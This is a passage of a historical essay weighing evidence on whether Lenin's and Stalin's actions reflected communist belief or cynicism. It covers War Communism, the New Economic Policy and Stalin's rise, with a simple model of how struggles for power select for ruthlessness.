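A note from late 1919 supports him well. In draft instructions for Ukraine, Lenin wrote that the Jews and townspeople there should be treated "with an iron rod" and kept out of government posts. In the margin he added that they should be referred to politely, as "Jewish petty bourgeoisie". Robert Conquest, who discussed the note in The New York Review of Books, did not think Lenin a racist in the usual sense. But here Lenin knowingly used a Marxist term to cover what he did not want to say openly.

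Isaac Steinberg, a Left SR who was justice minister in the first Soviet government, gave another damaging account of Lenin. After sailors murdered two former liberal ministers, Steinberg pressed Lenin to pursue the killers. Lenin showed him telegrams from sailors who refused to allow it and asked with "a cynical smile" whether Steinberg would go against them, according to an extract in a book from Athabasca University Press. Steinberg was a bitter opponent by the time he wrote this, so his memory of the smile deserves some caution.

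Pipes's collection is limited as evidence of Lenin's whole character because of how the documents were selected. Pipes chose them from some 3,700 Lenin papers that Soviet officials had held back because they made Lenin or the Soviet cause look bad. Reichman (1997), in *Richard Pipes. The Unknown Lenin*, counted 113 documents by or about Lenin but only 30 to 35 pages of substantive material. Many of the documents were short orders and telegrams, and a lack of idealism in them is weak evidence about Lenin's character.

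The British historian Robert Service drew on a much wider range of material for his 2000 biography of Lenin. He found that Lenin was fixed in his hatred of tsarist Russia and its backwardness, and in his faith that Marx had shown the way to socialism, but would compromise on everything else. Malia, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, called this "pragmatic fanaticism" and concluded that Lenin "wanted power for a purpose".

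Lenin's life before 1917 fits this account better than it fits Pipes's portrait. In 1914 his newspaper printed only 40,000 copies, and the police soon shut it down. During the war he read Hegel in a library in Berne. His family's money made exile easier, but leading a small, quarrelsome party from Switzerland was unlikely to bring him power.

Dmitri Volkogonov, a Soviet general who gained early access to the secret archives, revered Lenin for most of his life but came to blame him for the system that Stalin inherited. He makes a strong case that Lenin was cruel, but this does not necessarily mean that Lenin was a cynic. Service also traced Stalin's methods back to Lenin, yet considered Lenin a convinced Marxist.

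### The hanging order of August 1918

In the summer of 1918, peasants in Penza, a province south-east of Moscow, rebelled as the government seized grain to feed the cities. On 11 August Lenin sent his *Telegram to Comrades Kuraev, Bosh, Minkin, and other Penza communists*. He told them to hang at least 100 "kulaks", the Bolshevik term for rich peasants, publish their names, take all their grain and choose hostages. He wanted people for hundreds of versts around (a verst is about a kilometre) to "see, tremble, know and shout". He ended by telling the Penza communists to find "tougher people".

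Lenin set the number of people to be killed before anyone had identified them. He wanted them killed as an example to others, largely regardless of their individual guilt. The order is very strong evidence that he had few scruples about killing.

The hanging order is much weaker evidence of whether Lenin believed in communism. He justified the hangings by "the interest of the entire revolution" and described a final battle with the kulaks. A believer in class war might write this, but so might a dictator afraid of losing his grain supply, especially in a message to other communists. The order's secrecy also reveals little, because two days earlier Lenin had telegraphed Penza to demand "ruthless mass terror" against kulaks and priests, and a Soviet journal published that message in 1924.

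The surrounding telegrams also show how little Lenin knew. The rising was already over when he sent the order, according to The Anarchist Library's *A Century since the Bolshevik Crackdown of August 1918*. On 12 August he complained that he had heard nothing about its suppression, and a week later he called the local leaders' inactivity "criminal", so they had probably not done what he wanted. Also on 12 August, he told one of them to gather and publish facts about the Left SRs' part in the revolt. He may well have believed the Left SRs were involved, but he was asking for evidence for a conclusion he already found useful.

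### The letter on church valuables, March 1922

By March 1922 the civil war was over and millions of people were starving. The government had ordered valuables removed from churches, officially to buy food for the starving. In the town of Shuia a crowd resisted. On 19 March Lenin sent the Politburo a letter marked top secret and asked that nobody copy it.

Lenin argued that the famine was a unique opportunity. With "people being eaten" in the starving regions and corpses on the roads, most peasants would side with the government or at least not help the clergy. The party should therefore seize the church valuables now, with "the most frenzied and ruthless energy". It should arrest several dozen people in Shuia, hold a quick trial and shoot as many of the most influential as possible. The Politburo should instruct the judges orally. Only Mikhail Kalinin, the head of state, was to be publicly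 linked to the campaign.

Lenin hoped to raise several hundred million gold roubles, which he said were essential for government work, the economy and the Soviet position at an international conference in Genoa. He did not list food for the starving among the uses. He mentioned aid to the starving in his plan for the trial, where the defendants would be accused of opposing it. The campaign raised only about 4.5 million gold roubles that year, and about a million of that went to famine relief.

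This is much better evidence of deception than the hanging order. Von Geldern, in *Confiscating the Church Valuables*, calls the scheme "brutally cynical", which it was in the ordinary sense of the word. Lenin used people's pity for the starving to get money for other purposes and to destroy an enemy. There is no serious doubt that the letter is genuine. A copy reached the West around 1970, an official Soviet journal confirmed it in 1990, and a Russian museum site describes the typewritten original of *V.I. Lenin's letter to V.M. Molotov for the members of Politburo*, with a handwritten note of approval from Vyacheslav Molotov, a party secretary.

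Yet Lenin seems to have believed part of what he told his colleagues. He described a secret plan by reactionary clergy to defeat the Bolsheviks, which he inferred from newspaper reports, an unpublished news agency bulletin and a proclamation by the head of the church. That was thin evidence for a plot, but he had no obvious need to invent one for the Politburo, whose members were already hostile to the church.

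Lenin also had aims in the letter beyond personal power. He wanted to rebuild the economy and defend Soviet principles abroad, though he may have equated his own power with the survival of the revolution. The day before, in his *Letter to the Politbureau of the C.C., R.C.P.(B.)*, he had complained that the Moscow party was too lenient with "communist criminals, who deserve to be hanged". A leader who cared only about keeping his followers loyal might have protected these communists instead.

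The letter is the strongest evidence against any intention to give up power. Lenin wanted a victory that would secure the party's position "for decades" and shootings that would deter resistance for as long. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline of ten or twenty years he had given the Young Communists in 1920. He may have become less optimistic by 1922, or he may have been franker with the Politburo than with a young audience.

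## War Communism, 1918–1921: a plan for communism or an emergency measure

By 1920 the Bolsheviks were taking grain from the peasants by quota, running most of industry from Moscow, arresting private traders and planning for the end of money. In March 1921 they began to undo much of this. Lenin described the measures both as an attempt to build the society the Bolsheviks had promised and as a way to feed an army, in explanations given about six months apart. If they were trying to build that society, they believed in their method strongly enough to continue while the economy collapsed, but if they were only trying to feed an army, the measures reveal little about their beliefs.

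### How the system worked

The Bolsheviks inherited a state grain monopoly from the Provisional Government, which in 1917 had ordered peasants to sell all grain beyond their own needs to the state at a fixed price. To enforce this, officials had to know how much grain each household had, and in the spring of 1918 the Bolsheviks tried to find out by setting poor peasants against rich ones. They set up Committees of the Poor to report hidden grain and sent armed workers from the cities to collect it. Most villages united against them. Lih recounts in *Bread and Authority in Russia, 1914–1921* (1990) that a fifth of the workers in these detachments died between May and December. In Simbirsk province, officials threshed a sample field to estimate the harvest, but the peasants chose a poor field and threshed it badly, so the estimate showed a shortage in a province that had a surplus.

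The government began moving to a quota system in August 1918 and extended it to the whole country in January 1919. The food commissariat, or ministry, estimated how much grain the state needed and divided the total among the provinces. Officials there divided their share among counties, districts and villages. The local soviet decided what each household owed, and its members could lose their posts or go to prison if the village fell short. Peasants received paper money and occasionally cloth, salt or nails, but one senior food official estimated that goods covered only a fifth of what the state took. The government used a special Food-Supply Army against villages that refused, and this army had 77,000 members at its height in 1920.

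The Soviet state collected about 1.8 million tonnes of grain in 1918–1919 and 4.7 million in 1920–1921. The tsar's government and the Provisional Government that succeeded it had collected 5.3 million in 1916–1917.

The government nationalized the banks in December 1917 and large-scale industry in June 1918. Head offices in Moscow, one for each branch of industry, told the factories what to make and took the output without selling it. Paul Craig Roberts's *"War Communism"* (1970) describes a basic flaw that the Russian economist Boris Brutzkus saw in this arrangement. Without prices, the head offices had no common measure of cost. If one factory used ten tonnes of coal to make a hundred ploughs, and another used eight tonnes but twice as many workers, nobody in Moscow could tell which was more wasteful.

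In November 1918 the government banned most private trade. Townspeople went to the villages with sacks to barter for food, and armed patrols at the railway stations took the sacks. The ban never came close to stopping this trade. In the spring of 1919, according to figures Lih reproduces, workers' families in the towns got nearly half their bread on the free market.

Rations depended on class. Under the scheme Petrograd announced in the summer of 1918, a manual worker was to get about 24,300 calories a week and a person living on unearned income about 3,000. People soon found ways into the better categories. By October more than half the city was in the top category and only about one person in 800 in the bottom, so the scheme saved very little food.

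The state also conscripted labour. Peasants had to cut timber, cart goods and clear snow from the railways. In 1920 the government turned some army units into labour armies, and factory courts could send absent workers to a camp.

To pay for all this, the government printed money. In Moscow a pood of rye flour (about 16 kilograms) cost 1.1 roubles in 1914, 920 in the spring of 1919 and 120,000 in March 1921. Lenin wrote in his draft of the 1919 party programme that money could not disappear "at one stroke" but that the party should prepare to abolish it as fast as possible. By late 1920 city authorities had stopped charging for some services. At the same time, officials treated it as counter-revolutionary to encourage peasants to ask for goods instead of money, because the state had little besides money to pay them with.

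By 1921 large-scale industry was producing about a fifth as much as it had in 1913. Then drought struck the Volga region, which had supplied almost 60% of the state's grain in 1918–1919. Bolshevik officials admitted that the heavy grain collections there had worsened the famine of 1921–1922, which killed about five million people.

### The emergency reading

The British Marxist economist Maurice Dobb called the system "an empirical creation" that the government improvised because of scarcity and war. The historian E. H. Carr gave ideology more weight but thought the leaders had mostly found theoretical reasons for what they had to do anyway. On his account, inflation had already destroyed money by the time they argued for abolishing it. The British economist Alec Nove wrote that ideas and circumstances influenced each other, although he also stressed how desperate the circumstances were.

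Lih's research on the food supply is the best support for this reading. He avoids the term "War Communism" because the Bolsheviks coined it later to justify the policy that followed. He finds that the quota system began as a concession. A village that met its quota was supposed to be free of searches and further demands, which was milder than the class war of the previous summer. Officials often broke the promise, and Lenin admitted that they had sometimes collected the quota two or three times.

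Lih also doubts that the quotas caused the fall in farm output. In the main farming regions, the area sown per plough hardly changed, so peasants seem to have lacked equipment more than incentive. Russia's production of farm machinery had already dropped to a fifth of its pre-war level by 1916. With almost nothing to buy, peasants would have had little reason to grow a surplus even if the state had taken none of it.

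This is persuasive about why the crisis began, but less so about why it became so deep. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed Russia's national income for these years and found that the economy held up somewhat better during the world war than earlier estimates suggested, and did correspondingly worse in the civil war. So more of the damage than previously thought came after the Bolsheviks took power, though the fighting caused some of it.

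### The ideological reading

Roberts, an American economist, argued that the Bolsheviks were trying to carry out Marx's programme. Marxists wanted society to plan production for its own use instead of producing goods for sale. He saw taking the peasants' surplus and sending them factory goods in return as the core of that programme. The war changed only how the surplus was taken, which became armed confiscation. The Hungarian economist László Szamuely similarly traced the policies to an older socialist belief that markets and socialism could not coexist. Richard Pipes and Martin Malia both saw the policies as an attempt to introduce full communism in a hurry.

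Roberts made two good points against Dobb. He asked how Lenin could later call the policy a mistake if the Bolsheviks had been forced to adopt it. He also complained that Dobb relied on what Lenin said afterwards and cited no statement from the period that called the measures temporary.

Lih's sources partly answer the complaint, because they show that officials who believed in communism knew the grain quotas were not communist. In late 1919 the food commissar, Alexander Tsiurupa, told provincial officials that "while a fire is burning, we cannot permit the luxury of experiments". Preobrazhensky, who had just co-written *The ABC of Communism*, said in 1920 that the state took the peasants' surplus for almost nothing "only because of its poverty". Another official said the same year that the country still lacked a socialist way of procuring grain.

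But they did not regard the ban on private trade as a stopgap. Lih finds that nobody in the 1920 debate defended a legal grain market. Even David Dallin, a Menshevik who proposed replacing the quotas with a tax, insisted that he did not want free trade. Roberts was therefore largely wrong about the quotas but closer to the truth about the market.

The Italian economist Silvana Malle took a middle position in *The Economic Organization of War Communism* (1985). She thought the emergency forced the government to act, while ideology narrowed the responses it would consider. The grain policy fits her view well. Any Russian government in 1918 would have needed to get food to the cities, but a liberal one might have raised the price until peasants sold. The Bolsheviks did triple the fixed price in August 1918, but they would not let peasants and traders set the price.

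### Lenin's two explanations

Lenin's pamphlet *The Tax in Kind*, finished on 21 April 1921, defended the change of policy. He wrote, "It was the war and the ruin that forced us into War Communism", and called the system "a makeshift". He also said that the Bolsheviks deserved credit for it, because they could not otherwise have beaten the landowners and capitalists in a ruined peasant country.

Lenin gave a different account on 17 October 1921 in *The New Economic Policy and the Tasks of the Political Education Departments*, a speech to a congress of political education workers. He said that the party had made "the mistake of deciding to go over directly to communist production and distribution". It had thought that the quotas would bring in enough grain to supply the factories, and that this would amount to communism. He added that the party had never pictured the plan so clearly, but had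 acted roughly along those lines.

Lenin's April and October accounts overlap. In April he conceded that some communists had sinned "in thought, word and deed" by trying to suppress private exchange completely, and in October he still named the war as one cause of the mistake. But only the October account describes the policy as an attempt at communism.

Each explanation was useful to Lenin when he gave it. In April he was answering Mensheviks and other socialists who blamed the Bolsheviks for the disaster, and an emergency was a good excuse. By October he was answering communists who disliked the retreat. Calling War Communism a mistake kept them from arguing that it had been right in principle but badly timed, and so could be brought back.

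Lenin's October account still deserves more weight because it reflected badly on him. He told party workers that they had suffered a worse defeat on the economic front than any White army had inflicted on them, and he named the grain quotas as the main cause of the crisis. If he had cared only about his reputation, he could have gone on blaming the war.

Lenin's private notes also suggest that he had expected to keep much of War Communism after the war. His pamphlet *The Tax in Kind* called the system a makeshift, but in the *Plan of the Pamphlet The Tax in Kind* (1921) he put the word "War" in quotation marks and asked himself whether the new tax was a retreat or an advance. He also noted that in April 1920 the leaders had imagined moving from war to peace along the same lines of policy.

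### Checking the explanations against the dates

If the war forced these measures on the Bolsheviks, the measures should have begun with the fighting and eased once the Bolsheviks had won, and other governments under similar strain should have adopted similar ones. If the measures came from doctrine, some should have appeared before the fighting or expanded after it ended. Serious civil war began in the early summer of 1918. The Bolsheviks had beaten the main White armies by early 1920, and the last White army left Crimea that November.

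| Measure | Before the civil war | After the main White defeats | Parallels elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain quotas | Tsarist quotas in 1916–1917 | In force until March 1921 | Requisitions by the White armies |
| Nationalization | Banks, December 1917 | Small workshops, November 1920 | State control of war industry in Germany, mostly under private owners |
| Ban on private grain trade | State monopoly, 1917 | Closure of Moscow's Sukharevka market, late 1920 | Price controls and rationing in many countries |
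| Labour conscription | Lenin's draft decree, December 1917 | Labour armies, 1920 | German labour service law, 1916 |
| Moves towards abolishing money | Marxist theory only | Free rations and services, winter of 1920–1921 | None among the main warring states |
| State control of sowing | None | Sowing committees, December 1920 | British orders to plough up pasture, 1917 |

The grain quotas look most like an emergency measure. The tsar's last agriculture minister, Alexander Rittikh, had used the same method, and Bolshevik food officials later praised him for it. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Food Supply*, the tsar's government had also set up a special food council in 1915 and imposed rationing, without much success. Because governments with opposite aims used these methods, their use is weak evidence that the Bolsheviks were trying to build communism.

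The nationalization of the banks is harder to judge. Dobb thought the Bolsheviks nationalized them mainly to break a strike by bank employees. But Roberts pointed out that Lenin's draft decree also introduced general labour conscription and required every citizen to join a consumers' society. Neither measure was needed to end a bank strike, so Lenin had at least the outline of a planned economy in mind before the civil war, although in the spring of 1918 he warned the party's left wing against nationalizing faster than it could manage.

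In February 1920 Lenin told the Soviet executive that the problem of the war was solved "in the main". He praised the compulsory grain deliveries as a socialist method, saying "We are certain that it is the correct way", and did not suggest relaxing the system. He said the whole republic could become one great cooperative, perhaps within weeks or months. As Roberts noted, Lenin either believed this or felt he had to pretend to. We cannot tell which from a public speech, but his private note about April 1920 makes it more likely that he believed it.

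The clearest evidence is a decree of 29 November 1920, issued after the last White army had gone, that nationalized every workshop with more than five workers and an engine, or more than ten without one. The government could not supply the large factories it already owned, and food officials had warned in 1919 that too much regulation of handicrafts would hold up the goods they needed to exchange for grain. The decree did nothing to win the war and was likely to make the shortages worse, so the best explanation is that the leaders who issued it thought private business was wrong in itself and that the state would do better.

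Historians often cite the sowing committees of December 1920, which were to tell peasants what to sow and how much, as similar evidence. They are weaker evidence than the workshop decree because the harvest had just failed and the area under crops was shrinking, so the committees could have been a response to hunger, which continued after the fighting ended. Britain had also given farmers orders in 1917, when submarines threatened its food imports.

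Lih suggests that the officials also kept the trade ban because they feared their weak organization would collapse if it had to compete with legal traders. The state had almost nothing to sell, so peasants would take all their grain to the market. Valerian Osinskii, a leading advocate of the sowing committees, warned in December 1920 that opening even a "little door" to free trade would destroy the food policy. A cynic who wanted to keep control of the food supply could have reasoned the same way, so support for the ban is only moderate evidence of belief.

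### The retreat of 1921

By early 1921 peasants were in revolt in Tambov province and cutting railway lines in Siberia, and workers in Petrograd were about to strike. On 8 February the Politburo decided to replace the grain quotas with a tax and let peasants trade what was left locally. The Kronstadt sailors rebelled several weeks later, so their mutiny did not cause the decision, though it made it more urgent. That spring Kalinin said that if he had proposed a legal market four months earlier, Tsiurupa would have sent him to a lunatic asylum.

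In a speech to the party congress on 15 March, published as *Lenin Explains the Tax in Kind and the New Policy* (1921), Lenin openly called the tax "primarily and mainly a political question", because the fate of the revolution depended on relations between workers and peasants. He hoped the state would get much of its grain by exchanging manufactured goods for it, and had not planned on a national free market. But the state had too few goods and was too poorly organized to compete with private traders. Within months the government had to accept trade across the whole country.

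Lenin's return to the market does not show that he was sincere, because a cynic would have retreated too. He described the new policy as a detour, though some critics, then and later, took it as a sign that he had given up on communism. He admitted that the policy would revive capitalism and said the open question was whether the capitalists or the workers' state would win. He kept large-scale industry, the banks and foreign trade in state hands so that the state could win.

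The timing of the concession is better evidence of what the leaders believed than the concession itself. The Bolsheviks kept extending state control for months after the Tambov revolt began in August 1920, and gave way only when they thought they might lose power. Rulers with no attachment to the doctrine would have had good reason to placate the peasants sooner.

They also changed only part of the method. Lenin gave up the ban on trade, but in the same October speech he told his audience to "govern with a firmer hand than the capitalist governed before you". He was willing to try the market, abandon it and perhaps try it again, but he never treated one-party rule as an experiment. A man who only wanted to stay in office would have guarded the party's power just as closely.

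The new policy changed the views as well as the tactics of many officials who had run the grain quotas. Moishe Frumkin, a senior official in the food commissariat, supported the tax at the congress of March 1921 but spoke against legal trade. Once he saw that the market brought in food and made the state's work easier, he became one of its firmest supporters. He was still defending it at the end of the 1920s, when Stalin had decided to abolish it.

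## How the struggle for power in the 1920s favoured the ruthless

Stalin could abolish the New Economic Policy at the end of the 1920s because he had defeated every rival in the Politburo. His victory had looked unlikely in 1922. Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that 99% of his audience had known very little about Stalin before 1924. *Revolution and Politics in Russia*, which quotes the remark, describes Stalin as a politician who gained great power before he was famous.

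### The General Secretary's office

Stalin became General Secretary in April 1922. The party created the post to tidy up its administration, supervise the assignment of officials and enforce decisions, according to *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. With Lenin's approval, Stalin also organized the Politburo's meetings and controlled the agenda, according to a Hoover Institution article on the surviving transcripts.

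Many historians think Stalin used the office of General Secretary to build a following. The General Secretary influenced who ran each province, and the provincial secretaries influenced which delegates went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo and the General Secretary. In *Lenin's Succession*, Siegelbaum describes how Stalin brought trusted supporters into the central offices and tightened his control over provincial appointments.

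Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, finds very little archival evidence that Stalin picked officials for their loyalty to him. The party had grown from about 20,000 members in early 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s, and Stalin's staff could barely keep up. Their own records describe them as assigning officials "completely blindly". Harris argues that the succession struggle itself turned local party organizations against open debate.

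If Harris is right, Stalin was less of a mastermind than he is usually made out to be. But provincial secretaries who might lose their jobs because of open debate still had good reason to support a leader who would shut it down, whoever had appointed them.

Stalin also changed allies at the right moments. After Lenin fell ill, he joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, the head of the Red Army and by far the most famous of the four. In late 1923 Trotsky complained that orders from above were stifling discussion in the party, though he had earlier helped defeat two groups that said much the same. He lost his army post in January 1925. Zinoviev and Kamenev then turned against Stalin, and in 1926 they formed a United Opposition with Trotsky. Stalin beat them with the help of Bukharin, Alexei Rykov, who headed the government, and the trade union leader Mikhail Tomsky. In 1928 he turned on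 these three too and adopted ideas from the opposition they had just helped him defeat. Of the thirteen full and candidate members of the Politburo in August 1923, only four were still on it at the end of 1930.

Stalin probably won votes through his policies as well as his ruthlessness. He argued that the Soviet Union could build socialism without waiting for revolutions abroad, which made Trotsky seem to lack faith in the country. Kotkin concludes that Stalin beat Trotsky on ideology, a claim that the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site (2015) calls absurd. The historian Ronald Suny, interviewed in Meduza's *‘Bolshevik politics was warfare’* (2023), describes the Stalin of those years as a moderate who supported the NEP. But Stalin's policies do not explain how he could drop them in 1928 and then remove the men who still held them.

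### Lenin's warning

Lenin seems to have tried to stop Stalin. In December 1922, weakened by strokes, he dictated notes, later known as his testament, on six possible successors. He criticized Trotsky for "excessive self-assurance". In a postscript of 4 January 1923, he called Stalin "too rude" and proposed removing him as General Secretary.

The Central Committee heard the notes in May 1924. Zinoviev and Kamenev were still allied with Stalin against Trotsky, and the three kept the notes from causing trouble at the congress that month. Even Trotsky helped for a while. When the American writer Max Eastman publicized the testament, Trotsky called the claim that the Central Committee had concealed it "pure slander", according to Wikipedia's *Lenin's Testament*.

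Trotsky gave his own account of the affair from exile in *On Lenin's Testament* (1932). For decades nearly everyone accepted that Lenin had composed the notes, but in 2003 the Russian historian Valentin Sakharov argued that somebody who wanted Trotsky to lead the party had written them after April 1923. Kotkin also considers the evidence for Lenin's authorship weak, and has suggested that Lenin's wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, may have produced them.

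The arguments against forgery are stronger. The Swedish site Marxistarkiv's *Stalin och Lenins testamente* objects that Sakharov offers few facts and mostly reasons from what seems likely, for instance that Lenin was too ill to dictate and got on well with Stalin. Lenin's secretary typed five copies of the notes on his successors. The historian Christopher Read, quoted in a forum discussion called *Female ruler of Russia/USSR*, points out that Krupskaya did not think Stalin's rudeness to her was worth breaking off relations over, which he thinks undermines the forgery theory. None of the men Lenin criticized said the notes were fake, not even Stalin, who had the best reason to, although accusing Lenin's widow of forgery would have been risky.

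Whoever wrote the notes, the Central Committee believed they were Lenin's and still left Stalin in his post. The postscript warned about Stalin's character but did not question whether he believed in communism.

### The meeting of 8 September 1927

The Politburo made 31 verbatim transcripts between 1923 and 1938, which Western scholars did not know about until 2003. The Hoover Institution's *Bolshevik Discourse Before and After* prints part of the transcript for 8 September 1927. By then Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev had lost their seats as full members of the Politburo. They wanted the party to publish their platform and send it to party members before the next congress.

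Stalin had set the agenda and invited allies from the Central Control Commission, which enforced party discipline, so his opponents were badly outnumbered. Another ally, Jan Rudzutak, chaired the meeting. When Stalin's time ran out, Trotsky himself proposed giving him five more minutes.

Stalin asked his opponents in what organization's name they dared to speak "so insolently with the party". Zinoviev replied that every member had the right to address the congress. Stalin answered that the party had agreed to open discussion one month before the congress, and only after the Central Committee had published its proposals. The opposition wanted to start three months before, and he said the Central Committee could not break the rule for them. He added that they would probably not have a single delegate at the congress. Trotsky replied "Evidently", meaning that Stalin would make sure of it.

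Stalin's opponents complained that Lenin had treated his own opponents better. Stalin answered that Lenin had sent Tomsky and others away to distant regions, and had demanded in October 1917 that the party expel Zinoviev and Kamenev. When Trotsky accused him of hiding Lenin's testament, Stalin said that the whole party knew about it and that it "demolishes" Trotsky.

The meeting barred the opposition from distributing its platform and from contacting foreign communists who might publicize it. By the end of December the party had expelled all three men. Officials had prepared the transcript for circulation but then decided it was too sensitive.

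Stalin won partly because he debated well. The Hoover Institution's researchers find him skilled and Trotsky clumsy and badly prepared. But Stalin also decided who attended and when discussion could begin, and he treated criticism of himself as an attack on the party. Bukharin and Rykov were part of his majority that day.

By November 1932 it was dangerous to criticize Stalin even in private. The Politburo met to condemn A. P. Smirnov, a member of the Central Committee, and two other officials after informers reported what they had said about Stalin at private gatherings. The three claimed that many of those present had been drunk. Stalin told Smirnov that he was free to hold a negative view but had to tell the Central Committee. Smirnov and one of the others died in the Great Terror. In the 1920s a defeated leader had lost his post, his party card or his right to live in Moscow. The first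 executions of top leaders came in 1936. Of the 22 people other than Stalin who were full members of the Politburo between 1923 and 1938, only four died of natural causes.

### Why the unscrupulous tend to win

When one party holds all the power, no court, free press or rival party can protect the loser of a struggle at the top. A scrupulous contender will not break a promise to an ally or silence a critic, even when this would help him win. A ruthless contender can do both, as well as everything the scrupulous one does, so he should win more often, whatever the founders of the system wanted. Once losing can mean death, even a decent man has a reason to attack his rivals before they attack him.

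The economist Friedrich Hayek made a broader version of this argument in *Why the Worst Get on Top* (1944), where he set out to refute the idea that a totalitarian system would be harmless if good people ran it. He started from the premise that planning a whole economy requires agreement on a single set of goals, which a free majority will never reach. The planners must then either give up or let the largest united group impose its will.

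Hayek thought this group would attract the worst people. Educated people disagree more about values, so a large group that agrees on everything will tend to have low standards. Its leader can enlarge it by recruiting people who have no firm convictions and will accept a creed if they hear it often enough. Because people agree more easily on hating an enemy than on a positive goal, he can hold the group together by giving it a shared enemy, such as Jews in Germany or kulaks in Russia.

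Finally, the regime needs people to spy, deceive and terrorize, and those with moral objections will refuse or do the work badly. So "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power".

Hayek's account of the group fits the early Bolsheviks poorly, because they were few, mostly well educated and always quarrelling. It fits the mass party of the 1920s somewhat better. His argument about promotion is stronger because it needs no assumptions about education or taste. But Hayek went too far when he concluded that the leader's assistants "must have no ideals of their own". The work requires people who will do terrible things, and someone who believes these will bring about a just society may do them as readily as someone who does not. Hayek accepted that ordinary followers could be sincere but gave no good reason why officials could not be.

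The political scientist Gehlbach credits the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first formal model of how dictators choose between loyalty and competence in their subordinates. In the model, a dictator picks a vizier, or chief minister. A competent vizier governs better, but he is more dangerous because he can better judge when a plot would succeed. An insecure dictator therefore prefers a mediocre man who will stay loyal. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called this a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often no good for precise forecasts.

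In a later paper, Egorov and Sonin also considered repression. A ruler who represses his opponents faces fewer threats, but he has more to lose if he falls, so he puts even more weight on loyalty. Better-informed subordinates then cannot stop him from making a disastrous decision, and the paper cites Mao's Great Leap Forward as an example. Stalin told the Politburo in October 1938 that the party had lost many capable people in the purges, and that not all of them had been spies. He seemed pleased that they were so easy to replace.

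Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models the relationship between a dictator and the allies who put him in power. The dictator can use his position to take more power at their expense, and they can deter him only by threatening a coup. Svolik calls the dictatorship contested while that threat is credible, and established once the dictator has taken enough power that his allies can no longer remove him. Coups are dangerous, and each step the dictator takes may look too small to justify one. Stalin is a leading case in Svolik's book *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). His allies could probably have removed him in 1924 and again in 1927, but they thought they needed him against somebody else.

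### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how quickly this can work. Suppose that 20% of the contenders for power are ruthless, and that a ruthless contender beats a scrupulous one 70% of the time. Pair everyone at random and remove the losers. If *r* is the ruthless share before a round, the share afterwards is

*r*² + 0.7 × 2*r*(1 − *r*)

The first term covers pairs in which both are ruthless, and the second covers mixed pairs. After one round, the ruthless share of the survivors is 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.264, or about 26%. After five rounds it is about 63%. The table also shows the results if most contenders are ruthless from the start, or if the ruthless win only 40% of the mixed contests.

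| Round | 20% ruthless at the start, win 70% | 80% ruthless at the start, win 70% | 20% ruthless at the start, win 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 26% | 86% | 17% |
| 2 | 34% | 91% | 14% |
| 3 | 43% | 94% | 12% |
| 4 | 53% | 96% | 10% |
| 5 | 63% | 98% | 8% |

The calculation does not depend on whether the contenders are sincere. If half of the ruthless contenders and half of the scrupulous ones believe in a classless society, half of the survivors will too, but the survivors as a group will be far more ruthless than the original contenders. Kotkin told Patel in the interview *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history* that Stalin had joined the revolutionary underground to fight injustice, not to seek power. That may well be true, but it would not have made Stalin any less likely to win.

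Belief would affect who won only if it made people more or less ruthless. People who are certain that they are saving humanity may find it easier to justify betraying a colleague, in which case the struggle would favour believers. The struggle would favour cynics if conviction instead made people more scrupulous.

### How much this explains

Bolshevik rule was already harsh before the struggle began. Lenin had ordered hostage-taking and hangings in 1918, and the Hoover Institution's *The Four Faces of Stalin* notes that the basic machinery of repression already existed under Lenin. If 80% of the contenders were ruthless at the start, five rounds of selection would raise the share only to 98%, so selection can explain little of the difference between Lenin's rule and Stalin's.

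But Lenin and his colleagues had been far more ruthless towards class enemies than towards each other. Lenin wanted to expel Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1917, yet both soon held high office again. The party elite gasped in 1929 when Stalin announced that he would eliminate the richer peasants as a class, and nobody expected him to kill most of the elite too. Few of the contenders seem to have been ruthless towards their colleagues, so the struggle for power could still favour those who were.

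Stalin may simply have been an unusual man. A former secretary who defected in the 1920s said that lust for power was Stalin's only passion. Stalin also held power for longer than most dictators do. In Svolik's data on the second half of the twentieth century, the median authoritarian leader lasted only three and a half years. Suny insists that Stalin's victory was not inevitable, and Lenin's early death clearly helped him. We cannot tell from one case how much of his rise was due to selection for ruthlessness and how much to chance. Still, someone with Stalin's character would have been less likely to win where he had to face voters, and could have done less harm if he had won.

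Stephen Cohen's view that Bukharin offered a real alternative is a more serious challenge. In early 1928 Bukharin had the support of the heads of the government and the trade unions, and his policy would have placed much lighter demands on the peasants. He might have won, as a scrupulous contender does in three out of ten contests in the worked example. But Bukharin had helped establish that a minority could not take its case to the party's members, and within a year he was in the minority himself. In July 1928 he secretly visited Kamenev, whom he had helped to defeat and who could now do little for him, and complained that Stalin changed his theories to suit whichever rival he wanted to remove. A victory for Bukharin might have spared the peasants forced collectivization, but it would have left the next contender free to use Stalin's methods against him.

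Some later communist leaders were milder. Khrushchev gave minor posts to the colleagues who tried to remove him in 1957, and when others succeeded in 1964, they let him retire on a pension. Mikhail Gorbachev later rose to the top of the same party. *Stalin and Mao Dictators and Leaders* (Gill, 2023) argues that authoritarian rule is not always as ruthlessly competitive as most writers assume. These cases show that the ruthless do not always have an advantage. The last column of the table suggests a reason, which is that if the others unite against anyone who breaks the rules, the ruthless lose more often than they win and their share falls.

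A study of China by Leber and colleagues, described in PRI (2022), attributes the calmer successions after Mao's death to an old guard of senior figures. These figures had experience and loyal followers of their own, and they upheld a power-sharing arrangement that lasted more than three decades. Such people can restrain a leader only if they trust each other enough to act together. The Bolsheviks had an old guard in 1924, and Lenin's notes gave it grounds to remove Stalin, but its members feared Trotsky more than Stalin.

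## What Stalin's private papers show about his beliefs, 1925–1936

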